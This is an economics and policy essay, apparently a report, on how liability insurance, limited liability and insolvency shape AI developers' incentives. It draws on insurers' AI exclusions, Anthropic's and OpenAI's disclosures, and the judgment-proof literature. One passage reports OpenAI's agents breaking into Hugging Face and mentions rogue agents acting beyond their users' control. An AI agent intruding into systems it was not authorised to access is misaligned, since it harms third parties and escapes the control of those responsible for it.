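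Other weaknesses of cyber insurance would carry over to AI, and some would be worse. Insurers have written millions of cyber policies and still can't reliably tell which controls work, and a handful of AI developers would produce far fewer claims to learn from. Developers have the same reason as other companies to keep incident reports away from people who might sue them. Regulators could weaken this motive by requiring reports, as Schwarcz and Wolff propose, and by restricting their use in lawsuits, but that restriction would make it harder for victims to prove their claims.

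Correlated losses are a harder problem. A cyber insurer can cap its exposure to one cloud provider and still cover thousands of companies for ordinary attacks. For a frontier developer, correlated losses are much of the risk that matters, since one faulty model could harm many of its customers' customers at once. If insurers excluded these losses, as they excluded state-backed attacks, the developer would be insured for small accidents but not large ones, the opposite of what the evidence on effort supports.

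Fred Eslami of AM Best says that for several years big companies with sophisticated security have moved some or all of their cyber risk into captive insurers, which they own (*US Cyber-Insurance Premium Growth Slows as Surplus Lines Expand*). Official figures omit this business. Frontier developers belong to or work closely with companies of that size, and a developer that disliked an outside insurer's inspections could also move its risk into a captive unless the law prevented it.

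## What cover AI developers can buy, and what they carry themselves

Frontier developers can buy insurance for accidents that cost tens of millions of dollars, and perhaps a few hundred million, but they could cause far larger losses. Insurers are also preparing to exclude AI from the ordinary business policies that might have covered some of the difference.

### AI exclusions in general liability policies

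Most American companies carry commercial general liability insurance, which pays when they injure someone, damage property or commit certain other wrongs such as defamation. Insurers wrote the usual terms before generative AI was common, so many policies neither explicitly cover nor exclude AI losses, which the trade calls "silent" cover. The insurance broker Aon estimates that more than 90% of insured AI risk falls under silent cover, according to *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted in the Hindustan Times.

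The Insurance Services Office (ISO), a subsidiary of the data company Verisk, drafts standard wording that many American insurers use. It now offers three endorsements, or policy amendments, for generative AI. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) gives Verisk's description of them.

| Endorsement | Harm from generative AI that it excludes |
|---|---|
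| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage, under the part of the policy that covers a company's products and completed work |

Personal and advertising injury includes defamation and some invasions of privacy. A company with CG 40 48 in its policy could still claim if its chatbot's advice led to a physical injury, but not if the chatbot defamed someone.

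By mid-2026, insurers had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions for general liability policies in 49 states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. The number is large partly because insurers file separately in each state. CSIS counts just over 60 insurance groups that made the filings, and cites a news report that state regulators approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI.

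Insurers may never use the exclusions they file. AIG says it adopts ISO's forms automatically and has no current plans to apply this one. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who works on insurance disputes, told Jergler in July that nobody would know how widely insurers were using the exclusions until policies came up for renewal. Shortly before Anthropic listed its shares in November, Bloomberg Law still described the rollout as limited. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, has told leading insurers that it will advise clients to look elsewhere if they impose AI exclusions, so competition may slow their spread.

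Some insurers have gone further than ISO. W.R. Berkley's proposed wording bars claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. A customer could lose cover because the complaint mentioned AI, even if AI had nothing to do with the harm. Verisk is also considering exclusions for AI agents.

The ISO endorsements matter because general liability was one of the few kinds of insurance that clearly covered AI losses. In October 2025 the Geneva Association, an insurance industry think tank, published a grid of 14 kinds of AI risk against eight kinds of corporate insurance. Of the 112 combinations, it marked 13 as available, nine as limited and 90 as excluded. The 13 included cover for bodily injury and damage to physical property, which CG 40 47 and CG 35 08 remove.

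### Policies written for AI

A small group of insurers sells cover for AI by name. CSIS and the Journal give these maximum limits:

| Insurer | What it covers | Limit per customer |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re | Errors by an AI model, such as accuracy below an agreed level | $50m |
| Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company | Failures of AI agents | $50m |
| Armilla AI | Underperformance, false output and regulatory violations | $25m |

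The insurer CFC added explicit AI cover to seven of its products in June 2026, and Testudo, a British start-up, began selling cover for lawsuits over generative AI in January. A developer that bought the largest policy from each of the three insurers in the table would have only $125m of cover.

Policy wording may exclude much of what a frontier developer needs to insure. Bloomberg Law reports that some policies cover only a "declared and scheduled" model used for its declared purpose, and that others exclude "black-box" systems the customer cannot explain. Anthropic told investors that developers "cannot fully control any given output or behavior" of their models. An insurer could cite that admission to argue that the black-box exclusion applies to nearly any claim against a frontier developer.

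### What Anthropic and OpenAI have disclosed

In October 2026, Anthropic filed a registration statement with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, as companies do before selling shares to the public. It warned that a catastrophic AI incident could cause more harm than any single insurer, "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate," could cover, as CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports. It also called the AI insurance market "nascent and evolving" and said that it might face large uninsured losses, according to the National Law Review. Companies have a legal reason to list every conceivable risk in these filings, because a warning helps them if shareholders later sue, but a warning about the whole insurance industry's capacity is unusual.

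One large loss is Anthropic's copyright settlement, in which it agreed to pay $1.5bn to authors whose books it had allegedly used to train its models. It paid $300m in 2025 and still owed $1.2bn at the end of June 2026, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Book Settlement Leaves A Wider Copyright Fight Ahead*. Anthropic's stock market listing, which raised $81.3bn, made the last $450m due within 30 days (Entangled Text's *Anthropic's $81.3 billion IPO makes the last $450 million owed to authors* (2026)).

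CSIS says Anthropic paid the settlement from its own balance sheet. Insurers may have reimbursed some of it, but probably not most. If Anthropic had held $300m of cover, as OpenAI reportedly does, and its insurers had paid in full, Anthropic would still have borne 80% of the cost.

The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had bought up to $300m of cover for emerging AI risks through Aon. *Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms* reports that OpenAI had also discussed setting up a captive insurer. OpenAI said at the time that it did not have one and was evaluating different insurance structures.

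Developers also use contracts to reduce the risk they carry. OpenAI's standard business terms cap its liability at what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, and Anthropic's terms are comparable. If a customer that pays $2m a year loses $20m because of a model's error, the developer owes at most $2m. Its exposure share θ for that loss is 0.1, unless customers can judge the risk well enough to demand a lower price. CSIS reports that even large customers often accept such terms because only a few companies offer frontier models. The main exception is intellectual property, since both developers promise to indemnify business customers against infringement claims.

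### Three losses compared

In this example, a developer has a $10m deductible and a $300m policy limit. Its own funds are $131.7bn, the amount Anthropic held in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, according to figures quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. The law makes the developer liable for the whole loss, and the policy covers it. The last two columns give θ when the premium reflects none of the effect of the developer's safeguards (q = 0) and when it reflects half (q = 0.5).

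| Loss | Developer pays (R) | Insurer pays (I) | Uncharged (U) | θ at q = 0 | θ at q = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50m | $10m | $40m | 0 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| $5bn | $4.7bn | $0.3bn | 0 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| $500bn | $131.7bn | $0.3bn | $368bn | 0.26 | 0.26 |

The developer's incentive is strongest for the $5bn loss, where insurance covers so little that the insurer's pricing of safeguards hardly matters. Insurance covers most of the $50m loss, so the effect on θ depends heavily on how well the insurer prices safeguards. Nearly three-quarters of the $500bn loss falls on victims or taxpayers, and a better insurance premium would barely change that.

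The bottom row overstates what the developer could pay, because it assumes that all of the developer's cash goes to victims. thezvi quotes a Wall Street Journal estimate that Anthropic has committed to about $450bn of cloud computing over the next seven to ten years, mostly under contracts it can't cancel. However, if Anthropic added all the money from the share sale to its June cash, θ for the $500bn loss would rise to 0.43. The next section covers whether a developer could pay even a mid-sized judgment and stay in business.

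A smaller company can cover much less of a large loss. A start-up with $100m in the bank and a $25m policy could pay for the $50m loss but only $125m of the $5bn one, so its θ for the larger loss is at most 0.025.

Exclusions would change the top row most. If the developer's insurers refused to cover the $50m accident, θ would rise to 1.

The table also assumes that somebody makes the developer pay. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face asked OpenAI for a full log of their actions and $100m worth of computing power for community defenses. OpenAI had not agreed when CSIS published its account. OpenAI's reported cover is large enough for a loss of that size, but OpenAI is not charged for the loss unless a court or agreement requires payment. Insurers might also dispute the claim. Coverage under some cyber policies depends on how they define a "user", and if that means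 an employee or contractor, they may not cover a rogue agent's actions.

### Incentives without an insurer

Large developers' lack of insurance for mid-sized losses is less worrying for safety than it sounds. Suppose a $30m safeguard would cut the chance of the $5bn loss by one percentage point, preventing $50m of expected harm. The developer in the table would buy the safeguard, because it would save $47m even with a flat premium. If it could insure the whole $5bn at a q of 0.5, it would save only $25m and would not buy it.

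The victims are worse off without insurance, however, because they have to collect from a developer that may be losing customers and facing other lawsuits over the same accident. An insurer, whose solvency does not depend on the developer, would pay part of their compensation.

The developer also loses an outside inspector. Insurers that sell AI cover often test a model in simulation before setting a price, which Hindustan Times describes as a de facto audit. In principle, a small policy could provide this with almost no effect on the developer's incentives, since a $50m policy would lower its θ for a $5bn loss only from 1 to 0.99. But an insurer risking $50m has little reason to investigate how a $5bn accident might happen, and Trout's contacts in the industry said close attention starts with limits of about $100m.

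Gallagher Re, a reinsurance broker, concluded in June 2026 that insurers could not evaluate frontier systems because developers restricted releases and models had already mastered the benchmarks. CSIS quotes the broker as saying that insurers have to "price uncertainty rather than risk."

Cover for executives might be more useful. Directors-and-officers insurance protects them from personal liability, and David Sacks, a member of a White House task force on AI, has suggested that insurers could in some circumstances deny cover after someone reports a safety problem internally. Executives would then have a strong personal reason to deal with such reports, or to discourage staff from making them.

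### Estimates from companies that sell cover

The largest estimates of what developers might owe come from specialist AI insurers, which have an interest in selling cover. According to Hindustan Times, these insurers claim that the biggest companies are accumulating liabilities of tens or even hundreds of billions of dollars. George Lewin-Smith, Testudo's chief executive, says that those companies would buy billions of dollars of cover if it existed. CSIS uses Testudo's data to report that the total number of American lawsuits over generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025, a rate that is high partly because there were so few at the start.

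The evidence that cover is scarce is much stronger than the evidence for these estimates of how much developers will owe. Insurers have a strong incentive to advertise their highest limits, so a $50m ceiling is credible, and Anthropic has agreed to pay $1.5bn in a settlement. The estimates may still be right, and insurers that specialize in AI probably know more about the claims than anyone else outside the developers.

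### Allen's case that scarce cover slows adoption

In the CSIS paper, Gregory Allen argues that the insurance shortage holds back useful technology. Business customers routinely refuse to deal with suppliers that can't show proof of insurance, so he argues that an activity nobody will insure is effectively prohibited for many companies. He compares this to 2012, when the United States and its European allies cut Iran's oil exports by denying insurance to the tankers that carried them. He also contrasts American insurers' retreat with China, where four government bodies issued guidelines in March 2026 to expand insurance for AI and other priority technologies.

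The argument is strongest for small companies that use AI. Suppose a clinic could earn $200,000 a year from an AI tool that has a 1% chance each year of causing $10m of harm. The expected harm is $100,000, so the tool is worth using. But the clinic has only $3m, and a cautious owner might reject the tool for fear of losing everything. A reckless owner would count only her own expected loss of $30,000. She would use the tool even if it earned just $50,000, which could leave injured patients up to $7m short. Full cover priced at $130,000 would correct both mistakes.

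This reasoning applies much less to frontier developers, which have large cash reserves and have kept releasing models without full insurance. Allen also gives more evidence of insurers' filings than of companies abandoning projects. The law professors Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argued in May 2026 that concerns about whether AI can be insured would prove exaggerated or unwarranted. They said existing policies already pay some AI claims and a specialist market will develop, as it did for cyber risk. Allen replies that his proposals would bring that market years sooner.

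He would start with a database of AI incidents at NIST. Companies could report routine failures anonymously and receive some protection from enforcement, as American pilots do when they report near misses. A separate law would require reports of severe incidents in health care and critical infrastructure and keep those reports out of lawsuits. Better data could raise q.

He also proposes that the NAIC convene state and federal officials before ISO's wording becomes entrenched. They would recommend how broad exclusions should be, identify the losses nobody will insure, and set a deadline for insurers to state whether each type of policy covers AI. Lloyd's set such deadlines for cyber risk from 2019. Some insurers would respond by excluding AI, but their customers would find out before an accident instead of during a lawsuit.

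Allen also wants Congress to prepare a federal backstop for correlated losses above the layers that private insurers and the industry pay for. He would delay the backstop until there is enough data to set those layers.

The last proposal is that governments license independent verification organizations and speed up work on the standards these organizations check companies against. Fathom, which developed this approach, funded the paper. In response to Weil's concern about lenient verifiers, Allen points to public licensing and to state bills that bar verifiers' staff from holding shares in the companies they assess. Those rules would still let a developer choose its verifier. Allen's more promising idea is for California's elected insurance commissioner to encourage insurers to charge certified companies less. That would give insurers a financial stake in the verification, as Weil wants.

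## Developers who cannot pay: limited liability and insolvency

Like the reckless clinic owner described above, an AI company has little financial reason to worry about harm it could never pay for. Its shareholders have limited liability, so they can lose their investment but do not owe the company's debts. Any damages beyond the company's assets therefore fall into the uncharged layer.

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gave the standard account. Someone with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 like one of $30,000, because he loses everything in either case. He may therefore take too little care and engage in activities he should avoid. Shavell credits Summers (1983), in *The Case of the Disappearing Defendant*, with an earlier analysis of risk-neutral injurers who cannot buy insurance.

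Economists have since used "disappearing defendant" and "judgment-proof" as synonyms, though *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, by Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, proposes separating defendants whom victims cannot find from defendants who cannot pay. The distinction matters most for large losses. If victims can identify the developer only half the time, its exposure share θ is 0.5 whatever the size of the loss. If instead the developer has $50m in assets and no insurance, θ is 0.5 for a $100m loss but only 0.05 for a $1bn loss.

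### What limited assets do to care and scope

In the $100m example, an uninsured developer with $50m in assets can lose at most $50m. The $3m safeguard cuts the chance of that loss from 10% to 6%, which saves the developer $2m on average, so the developer doesn't buy it. The safeguard would be worth buying only if the developer had at least $75m in assets.

Limited assets also encourage launches that should not happen. Suppose launching the model would earn the owners $7m, which they could pay themselves before any accident. The safeguard and the remaining expected harm total $9m, so a solvent developer would not launch. The developer with $50m launches without the safeguard, because it expects to lose only $5m. Shavell gives the example of an electric utility with $100m in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars of harm.

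Such a company has little reason to insure voluntarily. Even if the premium reflected the risk exactly, full cover and the safeguard would cost the developer $9m, compared with the $5m it expects to lose without them. Half of the premium would pay for harm that the developer would otherwise leave to its victims. Shavell proves that a risk-neutral company whose assets are smaller than the possible loss never buys cover, and that a risk-averse one buys it only if its assets exceed some critical level. This is the main economic argument for making insurance compulsory, and Boomhower's study of oil and gas drillers offers some evidence that the requirement works.

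Negligence gives a company with few assets a stronger incentive to take care than strict liability does, provided that courts judge care accurately and presume causation once a victim has proved carelessness. Under strict liability, a safeguard only makes the developer less likely to have to pay, whereas under negligence it removes the obligation altogether. Under negligence, a developer with $30m that left out a $3m safeguard would expect to pay $3m in damages, so it would save nothing by leaving it out. However, negligence does not limit the scope of deployment once the developer has taken care.

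### Two reasons to take more care

The economist T. Randolph Beard noted in 1990 that a company without enough assets to cover the harm it causes may pay for safety partly with money that its victims would otherwise collect. If the developer with $50m buys the safeguard and the accident happens anyway, it has $3m less to pay them. The safeguard therefore costs the owners slightly less than $3m on average, and the assets the developer needs for the purchase to be worthwhile to them fall from $75m to $70.5m.

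The effect can even lead to too much care. Suppose the accident has a 60% chance of happening, and a $5m safeguard would cut this to 56%. The safeguard prevents only $4m of expected harm, so it is not worth its cost. But a developer with $60m keeps $24m on average without the safeguard and $24.2m with it, so the developer buys it. Trout cites Shavell's reply that the effect shrinks as accidents become less likely. For a catastrophe with a 1% chance of happening, victims would bear about 1% of a safeguard's cost, which is too little to matter. The effect also disappears when a safeguard reduces the size of the accident and not its probability. MacMinn's *On the Judgment Proof Problem* (2002) adds that the comparison between negligence and strict liability can change when care requires money instead of effort.

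Owners may also want to keep the company's future profits, which bankruptcy can take from them. If those profits are worth $25m, the developer with $50m in assets has $75m at stake and buys the $3m safeguard. The table shows how much each factor changes the result.

| Situation of an uninsured developer | Smallest assets at which it installs the safeguard |
|---|---|
| Strict liability | $75m |
| Strict liability, safeguard paid for out of the same assets | $70.5m |
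| Strict liability, future profits worth $25m also at stake | $50m |
| Negligence, causation presumed | $30m |

Trout draws on a model by Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric in which a company's wish to survive can raise or lower the care it takes. If an accident is the main threat to the company, its owners may take more care than a company with unlimited funds would. If the main threat is poor sales, each dollar spent on safety makes failure more likely, and care falls below what limited assets alone would predict. Studies have found that financially weak companies have less safe products and more workplace injuries. This fits the theory, but a shortage of cash could produce the same result even if owners never weighed their chances of survival.

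Many AI start-ups are in the second position. Trout describes companies that spend investors' money quickly and may lose their backing if they fall behind a rival. Their owners probably worry much more about losing that backing than about a rare catastrophe. If they also expect the government to rescue an important company after a disaster, they have even less to fear from a large judgment.

### Gambling near insolvency

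Debts make the problem worse. Suppose a developer has $50m in cash and owes lenders $60m at the end of the year. If it does nothing, the lenders take everything and the owners get nothing. It could instead release a poorly tested model, with an even chance of earning $100m or causing an accident that does $200m of harm.

If the release succeeds, the developer repays its lenders and the owners keep $90m. If it fails, the owners get nothing, as they would have without the release. On average the owners gain $45m, while owners, lenders and victims together lose $50m. If lenders and victims share the remaining cash in proportion to their claims, lenders lose about $14m on average and victims about $81m. Michael Jensen and William Meckling explained in 1976 why the shareholders of an indebted company may prefer risky projects that its lenders would reject.

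Higher damages would not deter these owners, because they would lose nothing even if the accident did $2bn of harm. The formula for θ overstates their incentive because it counts the $50m as money the developer pays, although the lenders would otherwise have received it. Retained losses affect the owners' decisions only if the owners would otherwise have kept the money. A start-up with no debts can face a similar choice if it will run out of cash in a few months unless its next model succeeds.

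George Akerlof and Paul Romer (1993) studied a simpler strategy, which they called looting. Owners who can leave their debts to others may pay themselves more than the company is worth and let it fail. One of their main examples was the savings and loan associations that collapsed in the United States in the 1980s, where government insurance had given depositors little reason to ask where their money went. Looting probably does not describe frontier developers that are raising enormous sums and spending them on computers. Gambling seems a more realistic danger, because a developer can gamble just by releasing a model sooner.

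### Moving assets out of victims' reach

A company can also arrange its finances so that victims find little to collect. *Strategic Judgment Proofing* (Che and Spier, 2005) begins with New York taxis, whose accidents rose by 41% in the 1990s. A taxi business's most valuable asset was its medallion, a license worth about $275,000. Owners borrowed heavily against their medallions, and secured lenders collect from an asset before accident victims do. Owners of large fleets also split their taxis among many companies with two or three medallions each. One man left permanently disabled by an accident won $3.2m from a jury but settled for $132,000.

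Che and Spier's numerical example shows why such borrowing is not always harmful. An entrepreneur borrows $300 to buy a medallion that keeps its value, and the business earns $200. An accident would cause $1,000 of harm. Taking care costs the owner $18 in effort and cuts the chance of an accident from 20% to 10%, so it is worthwhile for the owner only if an accident would cost them at least $180.

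| Financing or legal rule | What the owner loses in an accident | Takes care? |
|---|---|---|
| $300 of secured debt | $200 | Yes |
| $300 of debt that ranks behind victims | $167 | No |
| $300 of debt, with the lender liable for the harm | $100 | No |
| $500 of secured debt, with the extra $200 spent at once | 0 | No |

In this example, when the debt is secured, the lender is sure to be repaid and charges no interest. When victims rank first, the lender loses the $300 if there is an accident, so it charges about 11% interest. The owner then has less to lose and stops taking care. Victims collect $500 instead of $200 after each accident, so a rule that compensates them better can also cause more accidents.

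Left alone, the owner would choose the last row, borrowing against the $200 of earnings as well and taking the cash out of the company, because victims can claim any cash that stays. Owners can take it out by paying dividends, buying back shares or raising their own salaries. Courts can sometimes recover payments made when the company was already insolvent, so owners have a reason to take the money out early.

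Companies can sell equipment to another firm and lease it back, so that creditors cannot claim it if the company goes bankrupt. An AI developer that rents its computers from a cloud company also leaves victims without hardware to claim, even if it rents for ordinary business reasons. A developer could also put its riskiest experiments in a subsidiary with little money and still supervise the work. Victims would normally have to collect from the subsidiary.

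Companies can also use bankruptcy to limit claims after the harm has happened. In 2021 Johnson & Johnson, facing many thousands of claims that its talc products caused cancer, used a Texas law to move those claims into a new subsidiary. The subsidiary filed for bankruptcy within days, which halted individual lawsuits and would have let one court deal with all the claims. A federal appeals court ordered the case dismissed in January 2023 because the subsidiary, which had the right to call on roughly $60bn from its corporate group, was not in financial distress. In 2024 the US Supreme Court rejected a bankruptcy plan for Purdue Pharma, the maker of the painkiller OxyContin, that would have protected the Sackler family from opioid suits without the claimants' consent. The family owned Purdue and had taken about $11bn out of it. These rulings make the strategy harder but don't stop a company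 from putting dangerous work in a poorly funded subsidiary from the start.

### Evidence from hazardous industries

Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins (1990) studied industries with large, long-term hazards, where victims may fall ill years after a company exposes them to a harmful substance. According to Che and Spier, Ringleb and Wiggins found a 20% increase in the number of small American corporations between 1967 and 1980. They attributed the increase to large companies closing their risky operations and buying the same services from small firms, which had fewer assets to lose in a lawsuit.

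A count of companies cannot by itself show why they were founded. Che and Spier cite a 2002 study by Brooks, who found the opposite trend in the oil industry, where companies brought more of their operations in-house after liability for oil spills rose. He suggested that they needed closer control to take the greater care that the new rules required. Liability can therefore push a large company either to control a dangerous activity or to get rid of it, perhaps depending on how easily a court could trace the harm back to the company.

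Akey and Appel (2021), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, use a stronger research design. Federal appeals courts had disagreed about when a parent company must pay to clean up its subsidiary's pollution. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the Supreme Court ruled in the parents' favor, which strengthened their protection in some parts of the country and changed little in others. Akey and Appel compared how subsidiaries' emissions changed in the two areas and found that those whose parents gained protection increased their toxic emissions by 5% to 9%.

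Akey and Appel found that less solvent subsidiaries accounted for the increase in pollution, as the theory predicts, since a parent's liability matters only when its subsidiary cannot pay. These subsidiaries invested less in equipment to reduce pollution. Akey and Appel found no evidence that they produced more or that parents moved production between plants, so the extra pollution came from less care rather than more activity. An AI developer can expand much faster than a chemical plant, so limited liability might have a larger effect on its level of activity.

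The estimate covers one change in liability for cleanup costs. Other pollution laws still applied, so it doesn't measure what would happen if a parent company faced no legal consequences at all. The Strategic Management Society's *New study suggests major chemical corporations hide most polluting activities in subsidiaries* describes a study with a larger figure, in which one additional layer of corporate structure was associated with 39% more toxic emissions. That figure is much harder to interpret, because companies with dirtier operations may choose more layers.

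### Which AI developers could pay

Trout asked in mid-2025 which developers could survive a $20bn liability. He chose that amount because he thinks it is about the most that commercial insurers would cover for one company.

| Developer | Finances Trout reported | His judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft | Net assets and revenue each in the hundreds of billions of dollars | Could pay |
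| xAI | Annualized revenue of $100m, valued at $80bn | More able to pay than other start-ups |
| OpenAI | Revenue of $3.7bn in 2024, valued at $300bn | Uncertain |
| Anthropic | Annualized revenue of about $2bn, valued at about $60bn | Probably not, unless investors put in more money |
| Mistral | Annualized revenue of about $30m, valued at about $6bn | No |

Most of the start-ups' value lay in software, brands and staff. Victims can't recover damages by selling a research team, and California's ban on non-compete clauses lets employees join a rival as soon as their company is in trouble. Trout thought that OpenAI might raise the money if its investors stayed confident, or might fail quickly if they tried to sell their stakes.

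Trout's judgments about the richer companies depend on who would have to pay. He counts Elon Musk's fortune of about $374bn in xAI's favor, but limited liability normally protects a shareholder's own wealth, so Musk could choose whether to rescue the company. Alphabet's assets would also be safe from many claims if a separate subsidiary developed the model and a court respected the separation.

Anthropic's ability to pay a large judgment changed greatly within about a year. A $20bn judgment would have taken about 15% of the $131.7bn it held in June 2026, and its share sale has since added $81.3bn. The table shows θ for an uninsured loss, first if all this money were available, and then if other creditors also claimed $100bn and shared it with victims in proportion to their claims.

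| Loss | June funds, $131.7bn | June funds plus share sale, $213bn | $213bn, shared with $100bn of other claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20bn | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $200bn | 0.66 | 1 | 0.71 |
| $1tn | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.19 |

The last column is more realistic for a company with large contracts. If Anthropic paid $200bn to victims, the remaining $13bn would cover only about three months of payments on its reported $450bn of cloud commitments, and it would need new revenue to keep paying after that. In a bankruptcy, the cloud companies could claim damages for broken contracts after reselling the computing capacity. The $100bn for those claims is an invented figure.

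The large technology companies would probably survive a $200bn liability if investors still valued them in the trillions, although it could consume much of their net assets. A company like Mistral could not pay even $20bn. The $20bn test now mostly separates the largest developers from smaller ones, whose models may still be able to do great harm.

Trout concludes that insolvency is not the main distortion among frontier developers, and places more weight on the race for market share. He doubts that Sam Altman and Elon Musk would behave very differently if their companies had to hold $20bn, or even $80bn, in cash. This intuition is plausible, but it is not strong evidence about liability, because an executive who thinks an accident is nearly impossible would ignore the requirement too.

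Weil gives insolvency a much larger role. He argues that the worst harms from AI would far exceed what a company's assets would fetch in a liquidation, and that judgments above that value "deter nothing." Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, also thinks that no AI company could pay for a large enough catastrophe. He compares Hurricane Katrina, which did an estimated $125bn of damage, with the coronavirus pandemic, which cost the United States $16tn. Anthropic's $213bn could pay for the hurricane but only about 1.3% of the pandemic.

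Trout and Weil disagree partly because they have different losses in mind. Suppose a developer with $213bn faces a 1% chance of a $100bn loss and a 0.1% chance of a $16tn loss. Expected harm is $17bn, nearly all of it from the larger loss, and θ, the share of expected harm the developer could pay, is 0.07. If the chance of the larger loss is 0.001%, θ rises to 0.86. Nobody knows which probability is closer to the truth, so we can't tell from a developer's wealth alone whether insolvency is a serious distortion.

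Weil's phrase also needs some qualification. Owners who would lose a valuable company still have a strong reason to avoid a catastrophe. But they would lose the same amount whether the catastrophe cost $1tn or $16tn, so they would gain nothing from a system that could limit the damage to $1tn, however little the system cost the public.

### Minimum capital, parents and lenders

The simplest remedy is to require a company to hold enough assets to pay. In the $100m example, a $75m minimum would lead every developer allowed to operate to install the safeguard, but it would also exclude some that should operate. A developer with $20m in assets whose product brings a benefit of $15m should operate with the safeguard, because the total cost is only $9m. Shavell makes the same objection with a chemical plant that could do several million dollars of damage but causes expected losses of only $100,000.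 *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) also concludes that asset requirements can improve decisions about risk but may shut out companies that ought to operate.

A minimum capital requirement does not give a weak company more money. Trout points out that it raises the level at which the company must close, so it may bring more companies closer to failure and increase the temptation to gamble. It also has to apply continuously, because otherwise an owner could meet it on the first day and then withdraw the cash. A $20bn minimum for frontier developers would barely affect the richest companies but would exclude most start-ups. Linking the minimum to a model's dangerous capabilities would exclude fewer harmless businesses, but regulators would have to measure those capabilities.

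Lawmakers can instead extend liability to parent companies or shareholders. Shavell thinks this helps when the parent or shareholder has assets at stake and can control the company's conduct. A parent that appoints a subsidiary's managers meets both conditions, and Akey and Appel's results suggest that parent liability affects behavior. A rule for AI could make a parent liable whenever it directs a subsidiary's training or release decisions. Some parents might respond by using independent contractors, as Ringleb and Wiggins believed large companies did in hazardous industries.

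The law professors Henry Hansmann and Reinier Kraakman proposed in 1991 that shareholders should pay, in proportion to their holdings, any damages that a company could not. Someone who owned 0.001% of a developer with $100bn of unpaid damages would owe $1m. Small shareholders have little control over a company, but they would probably demand a lower price for shares in a dangerous one, which would make dangerous projects more expensive to finance. Collecting from millions of shareholders, many of them abroad or hidden behind funds, would be difficult, and investors who could not be pursued might buy the shares from those who could be.

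Making lenders liable for accidents can weaken a borrower's incentive to prevent them. Rohan Pitchford showed in 1995 that lenders who expect to pay victims charge more interest, which leaves the borrower with less to lose in an accident. In Che and Spier's example, the interest rate rises to 33% and the owner stops taking care. Later work found exceptions when lenders can write more flexible contracts or have more bargaining power. The argument for liability is stronger for a cloud company that finances a developer and can cut off its access to computing power, because it has much more control than an ordinary bank.

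Che and Spier prefer to limit how much secured debt can rank ahead of victims. In the taxi example, the first $300 of secured debt would keep priority and any further borrowing would rank behind victims. The owner would borrow only what the medallion cost and would take care. For an AI developer, lawmakers could set the limit at the purchase price of its computers. Computers lose value quickly, unlike the medallion in the example, so even a secured lender would face some risk and charge for it.

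None of these rules can make a company and the people behind it pay more than they own. Shavell also considers criminal penalties, because an executive can fear prison even when the company has no assets left to lose. Trials and prisons are costly, and most prosecutions require proof of personal wrongdoing. Criminal law is therefore better suited to an executive who hides a known danger, or strips a company of cash to avoid paying its victims, than to the risk that remains after a developer has been careful.

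## Compulsory insurance, captives and industry mutuals

A developer that cannot pay for all the harm it might cause has little financial reason to buy full cover, because much of the premium would protect only its victims. Compulsory insurance forces the developer to pay that premium or stay out of the business. Drivers, contractors and nuclear operators already face such requirements.

### What a mandate adds

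In the $100m example, an uninsured developer with $50m in assets skips the $3m safeguard because it would save only $2m. Suppose the law makes it insure the other $50m. A premium equal to expected claims would be $5m without the safeguard and $3m with it. The insurer passes on a share q of that $2m difference, so the developer buys the safeguard once q reaches 0.5. If q is zero, victims receive full compensation but the developer takes no more care than before.

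Even a flat premium affects whether the developer launches. In the earlier example, the developer launched a product worth $7m to it because it expected to lose only $5m. A $5m premium raises its expected cost to $10m, so it does not launch. The table compares a mandate with a rule that every developer must hold $75m in assets. The net result is the product's benefit minus the cost of any safeguard and all the expected harm. For simplicity, the developer pays the premium out of revenue, not from its $50m.

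| Rule for a developer with $50m | Installs safeguard? | Net result, product worth $15m | Net result, product worth $7m | Victims' shortfall after an accident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | $5m | −$3m | $50m |
| Minimum assets of $75m | Cannot operate | 0 | 0 | None |
| Compulsory cover, q = 0 | No | $5m | 0 (no launch) | None |
| Compulsory cover, q = 0.5 | Yes | $6m | 0 (no launch) | None |

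The asset rule stops the bad product but also the good one, which is Shavell's objection to such rules. The mandate keeps the good product on the market. However, the asset rule improves care by every developer that meets it without anyone inspecting safeguards, while the mandate does so only if the insurer can observe what the developer does. If q is likely to stay near zero, lawmakers have to choose between shutting out some worthwhile developers and letting them operate with too little care.

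A badly drafted mandate can lead developers to take less care. If the law lets a developer insure the whole $100m at a flat premium, the developer's exposure share θ falls from 0.5 to zero. It would then skip even a $1m safeguard that it would have bought without insurance. The law should therefore make the developer keep a deductible about as large as it can afford. Weil similarly wants any mandate to include cost-sharing.

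### Oil and gas producers in Texas

The best evidence on compulsory cover comes from a 2001 Texas law that required oil and gas producers to buy private cover for damage beyond their own assets, according to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019). Insurers based premiums on each producer's safety record and ability to pay for environmental damage. The cover was a bond, which weakens the customer's incentives less than liability insurance does because the company that issues it can usually try to recover any payout from the customer.

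In *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, Boomhower (2019) studied what happened when the requirement took effect in March 2002. Each producer had to comply when it next renewed its yearly license. The state regulator had assigned the renewal months and producers could not choose theirs, so Boomhower could compare the output of producers that already had bonds with that of producers that did not yet need them. He also compared exits and environmental damage before and after the change. The table, from the paper's online appendix, shows the share of producers that left the industry each year, with years starting in March.

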